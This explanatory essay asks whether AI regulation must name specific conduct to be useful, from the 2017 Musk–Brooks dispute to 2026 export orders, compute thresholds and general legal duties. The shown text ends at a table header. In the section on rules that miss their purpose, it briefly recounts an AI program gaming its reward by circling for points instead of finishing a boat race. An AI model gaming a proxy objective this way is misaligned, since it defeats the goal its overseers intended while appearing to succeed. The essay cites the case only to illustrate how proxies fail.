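# Must AI regulation be specific to be useful? General rules, early warnings and action before harm

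## The dispute and the terms it needs

AI regulation consists of the laws, treaties and public commitments through which governments and companies try to limit the harm that artificial intelligence may do. People have long disagreed about whether a law or a promise can do any good before anyone has worked out its details, and whether a warning can lead to sound policy before serious harm has occurred. Both disagreements were public by the summer of 2017, when Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, argued with Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner.

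### Musk and Brooks in 2017

On 15 July 2017 Musk spoke at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked him whether robots would take everybody's jobs, but Musk was more worried that AI would endanger society as a whole. According to the transcript in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he called AI "a rare case" in which regulation should be proactive, because by the time governments react it will be too late. Normally, he said, a lot of bad things happen, the public protests, and many years later a government sets up an agency over companies' objections. He thought the world could live with that delay for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, which hurt some people without endangering society as a whole. He also doubted that people would respond to an abstract danger until they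 saw robots killing people in the street. He wanted governments to act without waiting for what political scientists call a *focusing event*, a sudden, visible disaster that puts a problem on the political agenda.

He also argued that a company that holds back while its rivals build AI will lose to them and face questions from its shareholders about why it is so slow. Only a regulator, he said, can make all the companies slow down together. This argument is easier to accept than the one about civilisation, since it would apply to much smaller dangers.

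Musk was less clear about what the regulator should do. CBS News' *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* records that John Hickenlooper of Colorado and Doug Ducey of Arizona both pressed him for specifics. He answered that government should first understand the technology better, and that people would be extremely afraid once they were aware of it. NPR's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported that Ducey, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulations, was surprised that anyone would propose new ones "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". GeekWire reported that Musk wanted an agency straight away, but that its early task would be to "gain insight". On a Tesla earnings call that August, quoted in Korosec's *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he distinguished insight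 from oversight and said government should find out what is going on before deciding which rules are appropriate. He denied that he wanted to stop AI development.

That is much milder than what he had told the governors in Providence, where he described regulators who order companies to pause and let them go ahead once the regulators are convinced it is safe. Musk's remarks that summer can be read as describing either an agency that studies AI or a very different one that can withhold permission.

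Brooks responded two days after the speech, at a robotics event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas," he said, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Brooks was taking a jab at Musk, but he had picked a product on public roads, with a known maker and conduct that a regulator could describe. Gil Pratt, who ran Toyota's research institute, told the same audience that what people should worry about was the needless stoking of fear.

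Brooks made the full argument in December 2017 in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling*, a blog post in which he names no opponent. He wrote that a law on AI research must change at least one person's behaviour, or it achieves nothing except the smug satisfaction of having passed it. He asked supporters of control to show him one explicit change, including who would have to do what differently and how that would make the world safer. He wrote that he had not yet seen anyone suggest an explicit law or rule. He also argued that engineers could build swarms of killer drones without anything that people now call AI, since they had reached the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without it. He concluded that people who dislike what such weapons do should try to ban what the weapons do rather than the technology.

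Brooks did not oppose all AI regulation. In a September essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) found "rather sensible" some proposals by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, about regulating how people deploy AI. He scorned calls to regulate research and knowledge. He also believed that AI was weak and that machines with general intelligence were very far off. So he and Musk disagreed about the facts as well as the law, and one can accept Brooks's demand that people calling for regulation name the behaviour they want to change while rejecting his forecast.

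### Four questions that the argument runs together

The exchange mixes up how specific a text is, whether it binds anyone, how early it comes, and what evidence it needs. These can vary independently, as the example of an ordinary road shows.

Rules vary in how specific they are. A legislature can forbid driving faster than 65 miles an hour, or it can require everyone to drive at a reasonable speed. The speed limit is far more precise, but both are law, and the police can charge a driver under either.

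Now suppose a haulage company announces that its trucks will never go faster than 55. The promise is precise, but the company can drop it next week without breaking the law. So a text's precision doesn't determine whether it is binding. But people arguing about AI often treat "vague" and "toothless" as the same complaint.

*Early action* is regulation, or a commitment, that comes before the serious harm it addresses. For example, a council acts early if it posts a speed limit before a road opens rather than after the first fatal crash. The limit and the fine can be the same in both cases.

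The timing of a rule is separate from the evidence behind it, although a later rule has more history to draw on. A council that acts before the road opens may have decades of crash figures from similar roads. A council that acts a week after a crash may know only that there was a crash, and not whether the road was at fault or the driver was asleep. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, makes the general point that a technology can be new while the mechanism of its risks is old. A novel factory still burns fuel and produces waste, and chemists know what becomes of both. In such cases regulators can be both early and well informed. When they act early on poor information, they risk a *false alarm*, a warning that leads to regulation of a danger that later proves absent or much smaller than people feared.

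In these terms, Brooks's challenge was mainly about specificity and Ducey's was about evidence, so a reply to one does not answer the other. Musk could have met Brooks's demand by naming a precise rule and still have had no evidence to offer Ducey.

### Rules, duties and promises

A *specific rule* states in advance exactly what conduct it requires or forbids. For example, under a speed limit of 65 miles an hour, a court needs to know only how fast the car was going to decide whether the driver broke the rule, regardless of fog or traffic.

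A *general duty* is a binding requirement that states an aim and leaves courts or regulators to decide case by case what it requires. For example, to apply the rule "drive at a reasonable speed", a judge has to consider the weather, the traffic and the state of the road. Legal writers usually call this kind of requirement a "standard" or a "principle", but "standard" can be confused with the different kind of standards that engineers write.

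*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), an economic analysis, distinguishes rules from general duties by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide the content of a rule before people act, while the content of a general duty is decided afterwards. Kaplow treats this as separate from how detailed a law is. A speed rule can be a single number or a long table with a limit for every vehicle and every kind of weather, and lawmakers set the limits in advance in both cases. Kaplow also discusses a familiar weakness of rules, which is that they cover some conduct they shouldn't and miss some they should. A limit of 65 penalises a careful driver doing 70 on an empty motorway and spares a reckless one doing 60 in fog. A general duty can treat both drivers correctly, but it leaves them less sure beforehand what the law requires. Calling for general duties therefore doesn't imply that details are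 unimportant, since somebody still has to supply them later, when deciding a real case.

A *statement of intent* is a public but legally non-binding commitment to regulate or to behave in a certain way. It can be exact, like the haulage company's promise, or loose, like a minister's pledge to do something about speeding.

A *technical standard* is a detailed document, usually written by experts or industry bodies, that explains how to meet a legal requirement. For example, if the law requires people to drive at a reasonable speed, engineers might publish a method for calculating the safe speed on a bend from its radius, its slope and the grip of a wet surface. The legal duty stays as broad as before, but drivers have a practical way to meet it.

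A *framework agreement* is a treaty or law that sets an aim and a procedure and leaves the detailed obligations to later texts. For example, several countries might agree to reduce deaths from speeding, publish their figures every year and meet again to negotiate limits. Once they signed, their officials would have to start counting these deaths, but the agreement would not yet require any driver to slow down.

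Even an outright ban needs this kind of drafting. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), on the global governance of AI, says that bans, or "red lines", have a better historical record, but that the harm they are meant to prevent is difficult to specify. It sees support growing for a ban on military AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. It probably helps that this ban specifies where AI must not be used.

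### The Collingridge dilemma

The argument about timing is much older than the one about AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave it its standard form in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He called it the dilemma of control, and others now call it the *Collingridge dilemma*. He argued that people can still steer a technology while it is young, but that "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify doing so (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). By the time the consequences are plain, control has become slow and costly.

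*Social Control of Technological Risks* explains why a technology becomes harder to control as its effects become better known. A young technology is still changing, and many of its effects appear only after companies have built it at scale and people have arranged their lives around it. By then, there are firms, workers and customers who want it to continue. Hickenlooper described the same problem to NPR a few days after Musk's speech. Once government gets round to regulating, he said, "it means taking away something from somebody who's already got it."

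The dilemma alone favours neither side of the 2017 argument. Ducey was pointing to how little is known at the early stage, Musk was pointing to how hard it is to act at the late stage, and Collingridge claimed that both problems are real.

Collingridge did not conclude that control is hopeless. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation cite the dilemma far more than they engage with the rest of his work, which is largely about what to do. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open so that they never depend on one. He preferred technologies that still perform tolerably when somebody has made a mistake, and many small installations to a few enormous ones. He most valued *corrigibility*, the ease with which people can correct a decision that turns out badly. Hardly any of this requires predicting the particular harm. *If Innovation in AI Systematically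 Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) likewise describes him as an advocate of proactive governance that adapts to new evidence.

Industrial democracies have also controlled technology better than the bleakest version of the dilemma implies. Collingridge wrote after the pollution and nuclear controversies of the 1960s and 1970s. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that these democracies have since managed many environmental and safety risks well, especially where the mechanism of harm was familiar or where operators had built precaution into equipment and routine. They have done worse with newly discovered mechanisms, with risks that depend on how people and politics respond, and with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities", a phrase that fits general-purpose AI uncomfortably well. *Architecture Without an Architect?* is more reassuring. It argues that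 AI, unlike space travel or the early internet, mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under somebody's jurisdiction. Both papers can be right about different systems, since a regulator dealing with driving software already knows a great deal about cars but has less to go on with a model that can attempt almost any task on a computer.

### The question now

Much of what Brooks took for granted in 2017 no longer holds. He wrote then that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. *Frontier AI*, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, now writes software and carries out long tasks unaided. Real incidents have occurred, and some binding AI law exists, including the European Union's AI Act. Lawyers call the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change the "pacing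 problem". *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) reports the observation that generative AI developed faster than policy, with many risks becoming apparent only after wide deployment. Experience with present systems may also be a poor guide to later ones. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reports a warning from a scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly that preventing a critical incident today gives no assurance that people can keep control of more capable systems. The dispute is now about how far evidence from today's AI can justify rules for harms that have not happened, rather than about regulating a technology that has yet to arrive.

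There are four competing positions in this dispute. Brooks holds that a regulation is pointless unless it names the conduct it changes. A second position puts general duties first and details later because, as *Who Can Say No?* argues, debate stalls when people try to settle too many details before taking a first step. Musk argued in Providence that warning and action must come before the harm, because afterwards may be too late. The fourth position puts evidence and preparation before restrictions, though its supporters can still make an *if-then commitment*, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated capability or piece of evidence appears. A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, someone who wants a precise rule now agrees with Brooks that rules must be specific and with Musk that action must come before the harm.

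## The view that a regulation must name the conduct it changes

Brooks put his challenge as a question, but the question rests on an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A law on AI research or development is pointless unless it changes what at least one person does.
2. A law changes what people do only if it names the conduct that has to change.
3. Nobody who calls for control of AI has named any such conduct.
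4. So the laws they call for would be pointless.

Most of this comes directly from Brooks's December 2017 post. He never wrote that a law must name the conduct it changes, but his conclusion doesn't follow without that premise.

### Can a law work without naming conduct?

Almost everyone can accept that a law should change behaviour, provided that this includes preventing behaviour that would otherwise have started. Suppose a haulage company already keeps its trucks to 55 and a legislature then makes 55 the limit. No driver does anything differently the next morning, but the company can no longer drop its policy when a rival starts delivering faster. Brooks asked only what people would do differently from what they do now, which leaves out this effect.

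The step about naming the conduct is much weaker. For example, a legislature could set up an AI agency and give it engineers and the power to demand documents, without setting any rules for how AI is built. Officials would act differently first, and companies might follow once the agency had learned enough to write rules.

Brooks had himself endorsed something close to this as one of seventeen members of a panel for the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a long-running project at Stanford University. The panel's report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), recommended that every level of government acquire technical expertise in AI. The panel warned that without it, officials might refuse a promising application, or take the industry's word and approve one that nobody had vetted properly. The recommendation imposes no requirements on AI developers, yet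 the panel could explain how it would lead to better decisions about their applications.

A duty to report is a harder case for Brooks's critics. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, which oversees those models. The duty names the act of reporting but not the conduct that might cause the harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that such duties are valuable because regulators can't enforce the law against dangers they have never heard of. It also points out that their value depends on what counts as a "serious incident". If a company can decide that a near miss doesn't qualify, it may not report it. So a reporting duty can leave dangerous conduct undefined, but it still has to make clear what companies must report.

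A law can also change conduct through the threat of having to pay for harm. Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care not to injure others, and a carmaker that expects to pay for injuries will test its brakes even if no statute tells it how. But AI100's *Policy and Legal Considerations (Annotated)* (2021), a chapter of the panel's report, notes that courts normally compensate only for injuries that somebody could have foreseen. If an AI system behaves in a way its designers never expected, a court may find nobody liable. Liability therefore gives companies the least reason to guard against surprising harms, which people like Musk worry about most.

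These examples show that a legal text need not name the conduct it changes. They are still consistent with a more modest demand, that supporters of a law be able to describe how it will lead somebody to act differently. Brooks's wording fits this demand quite well, since he asked the people who wanted the law, rather than the law itself, for an explicit change. The slogan he complained about, "We must control it", doesn't meet even this demand, because it mentions no agency, no report and nobody who would have to pay. Its supporters had therefore given no good reason to pass a law, though a law they passed could still have been useful.

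### Fair notice

Lawyers wanted specific laws long before AI, but for a different reason. They thought people should be able to find out what the law demands before the state punishes them. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, American courts refuse to apply laws that are too unclear. In the leading case, *Connally v. General Construction Company* (1926), the Supreme Court stopped Oklahoma from enforcing a law that made it a crime for state contractors to pay less than the "current rate" of daily wages in the "locality" of the work. Wages varied from job to job and nobody could tell where a locality ended, so people "of common intelligence" would have had to guess what the law meant.

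Even the duty to drive at a reasonable speed has faced this objection. Montana once had no numerical daytime speed limit for cars and required only a "reasonable and proper" speed. In *State v. Stanko* (1998), the state's supreme court overturned the conviction of a man who had driven at 85 miles an hour, holding that the law gave drivers too little idea of how fast was too fast. The legislature adopted a numerical limit the following year.

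A criminal law requiring companies to "develop AI safely" could fail in the same way, because an engineer would have to guess whether it forbade releasing a model after two weeks of testing, or after two months.

However, courts tolerate more vagueness when the penalty is civil, and the details need not be in the statute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), a paper on regulating frontier AI, treats specificity as a separate choice for legislation, regulations and voluntary technical standards. A legislature can pass a broad duty and still give companies fair notice, provided that a regulator publishes precise requirements before it penalises anyone.

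### Who gets to decide

A vague law also gives power to the officials who interpret it. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for all customers. The order came in a private letter, and Chris McGuire told ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on technology and China, that some of its details were still not public.

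Weeks later, according to The Next Web (2026), officials pressed OpenAI to delay the public launch of its GPT-5.6 models and give early access only to partners the government had vetted. The government had eased both restrictions by July, but critics thought the restrictions looked like a licensing system whose rules were not public.

The order was extremely specific, although at first it looks like a perfect example of what vague law allows. It named one company, two models and the people who must not use them. Other developers, however, had no published test that they could have read beforehand. The process was bad even though Brooks's question of who has to do what differently had a clear answer in June 2026.

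Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Fortune (2026) that the government was right to act on an urgent cybersecurity risk, but had found that export control was the only regulatory tool it could use. Legal experts doubted that export controls written before companies offered models over the internet would hold up in court. If Smith is right, the officials improvised partly because Congress had not given them a better tool. A general AI law with a published procedure might have left them less room to improvise, even if it contained little about particular models.

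Unclear or open-ended regulation may also favour large companies, which can afford lawyers to argue about what it means. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes a related point about government licences for AI models. It says big companies can easily meet the burden of getting one, but smaller competitors and nonprofits may not be able to, and independent open-source developers might have to give up. This is a good argument against licensing small developers, but a weaker one for specificity, because a licensing scheme can be very detailed, and a long list of precise requirements also favours companies with compliance departments.

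### Laws that mainly reassure

The political scientist Murray Edelman made a more serious version of Brooks's point about smug satisfaction. In *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964), he argued that many laws reassure the public without giving it much else. People stop paying attention once they see that the government has responded to their worry, but well-organised interests keep watching and get most of what they want when officials administer the law. If he was right, a vague AI law could be worse than none, because it would use up public pressure that might have produced a better one.

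The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar problem inside companies. She studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws, which banned discrimination but left it unclear how employers should comply. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote policies and created complaint procedures. These were visible signs of compliance, whether or not hiring and promotion changed much. Over time judges came to treat them as evidence of compliance, so employers had helped to decide what the law required of them. An AI company could respond similarly to a vague safety duty, by appointing a safety board and publishing an impressive-looking policy.

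But companies can also obey a detailed rule only superficially. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future*, another part of the report that Brooks co-wrote, describes research by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan on privacy regulation in the United States and four European countries. Spain and France had strict, detailed rules, and companies there concentrated on avoiding fines. The United States and Germany combined vaguer goals with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement. Companies there hired professional privacy staff and were more likely to treat privacy as their own responsibility.

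The comparison suggests that precise wording matters less than having outsiders who can see what a company is doing and put pressure on it. It doesn't show how much the vaguer goals helped, because the countries that had them also had the transparency and the enforcement. The panel wanted AI regulators to learn from this experience. Brooks had put his name to this report, which praised broad legal mandates, fifteen months before he wrote that he had yet to hear anyone suggest an explicit rule.

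### Why "AI" is a poor thing to regulate

The same panel is better known for its consensus, recorded by AI100, that "attempts to regulate 'AI' in general would be misguided", a statement that opponents of AI regulation still like. The panel reasoned that AI has no clear definition and that the risks differ greatly from one field to another. It wanted each industry to have its own rules on software that includes AI. *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology, quoted the statement with approval as calls to regulate AI research were growing.

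The panel's own account of AI shows how hard the term is to define in law. It placed intelligence on a spectrum that includes thermostats, cruise control and programs that play the board game Go, so a law based on that spectrum would cover thermostats. It also observed that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it, so a law based on everyday speech would cover less as systems became familiar.

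Matthew Guariglia told a congressional subcommittee on behalf of EFF that the term "AI" seems to cover more technologies by the day (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia, Ph.D*, 2026). He contrasted a general-purpose model that compiles everything available about a citizen with a small model that makes a website easier for people with poor sight to use. The first is a serious threat to privacy and the second much less of one, but a law on "AI" covers both. Adams, Singh and colleagues add that lawmakers reuse one another's definitions, so a careless one can spread into other laws and then into enforcement (*Defining Technologies of our Time*, 2026).

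*Mapping AI Policy* (2026) starts from the harm that a law addresses, such as biased automated decisions or the loss of privacy, and then considers how to design the intervention and which actor to target. This is close to what Brooks wanted, although it lets lawmakers identify the harm before the conduct they want to change.

Most AI laws can avoid the definition problem by covering only part of the field. The AI Act's incident-reporting duty applies only to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which excludes thermostats under any definition of intelligence. Congress has also often let agencies interpret definitions, as Adams and colleagues note, so it doesn't have to find wording that will always be right.

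The panel's case for regulating AI industry by industry is also weaker now. In 2016 AI100 found no "general purpose" AI, and each application took years of specialised work, so a regulator could treat a medical system or a trading system as a separate product. Today the same model can answer a doctor's questions, write a bank's software and, with the right tools attached, send emails on its own. If the model has a dangerous flaw, it makes little sense for the hospital regulator and the banking regulator to look for it separately. The panel was still right that the uses differ, and a hospital needs rules that a bank does not, but there is now a good case for somebody to examine the model itself as well.

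### Precise rules that went wrong

EFF has probably done the most to turn this outlook into a practical test. Its guide for policymakers is undated, though its links suggest that it was new in 2023. The guide lists seven questions for policymakers to ask about a proposal. Three are whether the proposal is necessary and properly focused, whether the harm is documented, and whether speculative dangers are crowding out known ones. The others are whether the proposal would entrench large companies, whether it can adapt as the technology changes, whether it would reduce the harm, and how it would affect other public interests such as free expression.

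These are good questions, but they don't all favour specificity. EFF warns that a rule that looks sensible now can become a security weakness later, which is mainly a danger of precise rules. Its discussion of watermarks shows the problem. A law requiring AI companies to mark the images their systems produce would name the conduct exactly. But OpenAI's image generator DALL-E put a few coloured squares in the corner of each picture, and anyone who wanted to deceive people could crop them out. Even marks hidden within an image have almost always failed against people determined to remove them.

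The best-known precedent is encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, used it to argue against government control of AI in a *Hardcore Software* essay of 29 September 2026. He presents encryption as part of a longer American pattern in which government control of a technology has gone together with its abuse.

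Freethink's *Governing AGI* describes how the policy backfired in the 1990s. The United States limited the keys in exported software to 40 bits to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption. An attacker might have to try about 1.1 trillion possible values to find a 40-bit key, and each extra bit doubles that number. Software companies did not want to maintain a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else. The weak version became the default worldwide, including in the United States, which made everyone less secure.

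The comparison with AI is good in at least one respect. In June 2026 the government again used export controls against foreigners, and Americans again lost out, because Anthropic turned its models off for everyone. But Anthropic could withdraw its models in an afternoon and restore them a few weeks later, whereas nobody could recall a program already on millions of computers.

But the encryption rule is an awkward example for anyone who thinks that AI regulation should be specific. It contained an exact number, everyone knew who had to do what differently, and it changed behaviour on a huge scale. Yet it failed the last part of Brooks's challenge, which was to explain how the change would make the world safer. Legislators who can explain this have learned something about the problem. If they can only name a number, they may have picked the wrong one.

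Lawmakers can write a good narrow rule that names who must stop doing what. For example, Guariglia asked Congress to pass the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which the House of Representatives approved in 2024 by 219 votes to 199. It would forbid the government to buy personal data that it would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The bill restricts an act rather than a technology, as Brooks recommended for weapons, so it would protect people whether officials fed the data to an AI model or read it themselves.

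### Relying on the law that already exists

Many of these writers think that governments need fewer new AI laws because existing laws already cover much of what new ones would. Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss this argument in *Steven Sinofsky*, a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z, and Sinofsky says that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they understand it. The firm invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in this conclusion. EFF, which has no such interest, also tells lawmakers who fear AI misinformation to start by enforcing fraud and defamation laws.

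Old laws can apply to technology they weren't written for. According to AI100, the US road safety regulator had determined by 2016 that a self-driving system could count as the "driver" of a car, so it could apply rules written for people to a machine. The Food and Drug Administration already oversaw AI in medical devices, and the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw drones.

However, old laws rested on the assumption that some things were hard to do. Guariglia points out that many protections against surveillance relied on it being difficult, since following one person took a lot of work and nobody could search through years of that person's movements afterwards. AI makes both easy. It has also greatly reduced the skill people need to find security holes in software. An act can become far more common while its legal status stays the same, and a law that worked when few people could commit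 an offence may not work when many can.

The law that these writers rely on is also unspecific. Negligence law requires reasonable care. The federal mail fraud statute covers "any scheme or artifice to defraud", without listing the schemes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, is so unclear that in 2016 the AI100 panel could not say whether it let researchers take apart a company's AI system to test it. The panel wanted the government to remove this obstacle to testing, which is one way to find out whether a system is safe.

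EFF has a good answer, at least for fraud and defamation. Courts have spent decades working out what these laws cover and balancing them against free expression, so a lawyer can look up details that a new duty to "develop AI responsibly" would leave open. This gives existing law an advantage over any new general AI duty. But courts worked out those details by deciding cases under laws that did not originally contain them, so people who rely on fraud and negligence law already accept that a law can be useful before anyone has settled exactly what it requires.

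## The view that general duties come first and details later

Some writers on AI want legislatures to enact a short, binding duty now, such as a duty to keep the risks from frontier AI at an acceptable level, and let companies, regulators and courts work out the details later. Legislatures would then be doing deliberately what courts did slowly with fraud and negligence. To answer Brooks, supporters have to explain how such a duty could make anyone act differently before the details are worked out.

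### How a duty can work before its details exist

The simplest explanation is that companies don't want to pay for accidents. In an invented example, a developer thinks there is a 3% chance that its new model will cause an accident that would cost it $400 million. A $5 million programme of tests would cut the chance to 1%. On average, the tests would save the company $8 million in accident costs, so they are worth buying even though the law has no rule about tests.

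That calculation assumes that a court would hold the developer responsible. If there is a 50% chance that it would, the expected saving falls to $4 million, and the tests cost more than they are expected to save. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Regulating Multifunctionality*, warn that this kind of uncertainty may weaken liability's preventive effect. With AI, it is also unclear whether a court would blame the company that trained the model, the supplier of the data, the business that built a product on the model, or the person who used it.

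A government can also enforce a duty before anything goes wrong. *From Principles to Rules* suggests requiring developers to submit a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to release. A regulator could reject a weak safety case even if no statute listed the experiments it should contain.

General duties also make the people who know the most about a model responsible for testing it. A model may have abilities that don't appear when it is asked a plain question. Testers bring these out by rewording the request, giving the model tools or training it a little further, a process called *elicitation*. The techniques that work vary by model, and a developer's staff usually know which suit theirs. A government's testing protocol could therefore miss a dangerous ability that the developer's engineers would have found. A duty to test adequately requires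 them to look for it and gives them a reason to invent better tests, whereas a company that must follow a fixed protocol gains little by improving on it.

A general law can also authorize an agency to write rules later, and American controls on chip exports show why this helps. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by Winter and Bullock, describes how the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia modified its chips to comply with the rule and kept selling them there. In October 2023 the department extended the rule to the modified chips and waived the usual 30-day wait before it took effect. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that if companies redesigned their chips again she would control the new ones "the very next day". The department had taken a year to respond to the modified chips, but Congress would probably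 have needed longer.

Finally, a general law may affect people who are planning several years ahead. If a legislature has said that developers will have to account for what their models do, an engineer may build in detailed records from the start, because adding them later would cost more. An investor may prefer a company that can show what it tested. This effect is plausible but the most speculative of these. *From Principles to Rules* acknowledges that legal certainty encourages long-term investment, and a broad duty offers less certainty than a specific rule. Workplace safety law and framework treaties provide better evidence than anything in AI so far.

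### When a rule is worth writing

Even if a general duty works, a precise rule might work better. Kaplow compared their costs. Rules usually take more work to create, because lawmakers have to study the problem and settle the answer in advance. General duties take more work to use, because everyone who wants to obey one has to figure out what it requires, and a judge may have to do so again afterwards. The better choice therefore depends largely on how often people will use the law. A speed limit is worth setting carefully because millions of drivers use it every day, but a rule for a situation that comes up twice in a decade may not be worth the effort of writing it.

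Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $2,000 each time somebody applies it. A general duty costs only $100,000 to write but $30,000 each time, because lawyers and experts have to argue over what it means. The rule costs $900,000 more to write but $28,000 less per case, so it becomes cheaper overall after about 32 cases.

Now suppose the technology changes so fast that lawmakers have to write the rule five times. The total cost of writing it rises to $5 million, and the rule is cheaper only after 175 cases.

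| Total cost after | 20 cases | 100 cases | 200 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | $700,000 | $3,100,000 | $6,100,000 |
| Rule, written once | $1,040,000 | $1,200,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Rule, written five times | $5,040,000 | $5,200,000 | $5,400,000 |

For frontier AI, the choice between a rule and a duty depends on how long a rule would stay useful, which is hard to know in advance. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to adopt safety policies for their most capable models. If each released two such models a year, there would be 32 cases a year. On the invented figures, a rule that lasted two years would be much cheaper than a duty, but one that needed rewriting every year would never become cheaper.

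These sums are too simple, partly because they use the same cost for every case under the duty. Later cases get easier once courts have settled the early ones. If the cost per case fell to $10,000 after the first 20 cases, a rule written once would not become cheaper than the duty until the 63rd case.

The sums also leave out the harm that the law is meant to prevent. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. This favours rules if their content is right, but people will also follow rules more reliably when the content is wrong.

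Another omission is that regulators may not know what compliance would cost each company. *Rules and Standards when Compliance Costs are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) models this problem. Under a general duty, companies act first, and the regulator learns something about their costs from their actions before setting the requirement. The requirement then fits better, but a company that guessed wrong has to change course. General duties therefore look best when costs are very uncertain and changing course is cheap. For AI, that probably makes them better suited to monitoring a model in use than to decisions about how to train it, since retraining can take months and cost a lot.

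Kotowski and colleagues also found that large companies may act strategically to influence the final requirement. A developer that could easily do three months of testing might do only three weeks, hoping the regulator will conclude that the industry can't manage more. A rule fixed in advance makes this pointless, although companies can still lobby over its content. Frontier AI has a few very large developers, so this is a serious weakness in the case for starting with general duties.

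### Rules that miss their purpose

Rules often need rewriting because legislators can't easily measure what they care about. They regulate a *proxy*, something easier to measure, and hope that it keeps tracking their real goal. Winter and Bullock compare this with a well-known failure in AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat race in a video game, but rewarded it for scoring points. The program learned to drive in tight circles and collect the same bonuses over and over, crashing into other boats and sometimes catching fire, without ever finishing the race.

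The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 failed almost as badly. Congress expected digital tape recorders to become common in American homes, so it made buyers of digital recording equipment pay royalties as part of the price. But the law's definition of a digital music recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When the record industry sued the maker of the Rio, an early MP3 player, the court found that the law did not cover the device because it copied music from a hard drive. The court, ruling less than seven years after the law passed, accepted that its decision would "effectively eviscerate the Act".

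American export controls on supercomputers lasted longer but had to be revised repeatedly. The government defined a supercomputer by how many operations it could theoretically perform per second. It raised the threshold six times, from 195 million in 1991 to 85,000 million by the end of 2000, as foreign companies brought out faster machines. By then people could also link ordinary computers together to outperform most supercomputers, so no threshold could work, but the government kept measuring computers this way until 2006.

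Regulators now use a similar proxy for AI. Under a *compute threshold*, a rule applies to any model whose training took more than a set number of calculations. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set the number at 10<sup>26</sup> for most models. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. According to Winter and Bullock, the cost of training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5 between 2017 and 2021. A fixed threshold will eventually miss dangerous models that took little computing, as well as catching harmless ones that took a lot.

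However, vague laws can misfire too. Winter and Bullock describe the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act as a law that essentially prohibited "doing bad things with a computer". Read literally, its ban on unauthorised access made it a crime to share a password with a partner or to check social media at work against an employer's policy. Prosecutors brought several such cases, and the courts later narrowed the law. As a criminal statute, it is a poor model for the duties people propose for AI, but it does show that a law can still misfire when legislators leave out specific numbers.

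The article's cases were selected to illustrate failure, so they don't show how often precise rules fail or whether general laws fail less. Its proposed remedies would help either kind of law. They include stating the law's purpose in the text, regularly reviewing whether the law achieves it, and letting agencies make changes quickly. The article acknowledges that agencies often treat such reviews as a formality and that there is little evidence on how well statements of purpose work.

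*Law Proofing the Future (2026)* is more sceptical of new law altogether. It calls the belief that rapid technical change needs equally rapid lawmaking "deeply intuitive, widely held, and often wrong". It mainly criticises prescriptive law, so supporters of general duties can agree with much of it, although a general duty is also a new law.

### A plan for frontier AI

*From Principles to Rules*, a 2024 paper by Jonas Schuett and four colleagues, is the fullest attempt to apply these ideas to AI. They argue that rules are easier to check and cheaper to enforce, and give companies more certainty. But a good rule is hard to write without knowing what conduct would be adequate, and companies may look for loopholes. The paper cites Volkswagen, whose diesel cars passed emissions tests but polluted far more on the road. General duties last longer and leave room for invention, but they make it harder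 to say who is responsible when something goes wrong.

The paper argues that lawmakers don't have to pick one approach for everything. It examines nine safety practices that the British government listed in 2023 and considers how specific a legal requirement for each should be. The factors it weighs are how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows what would reduce it, how much certainty companies need, and whether companies' interests match the public's.

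| Practice | How specific for now | Main reason |
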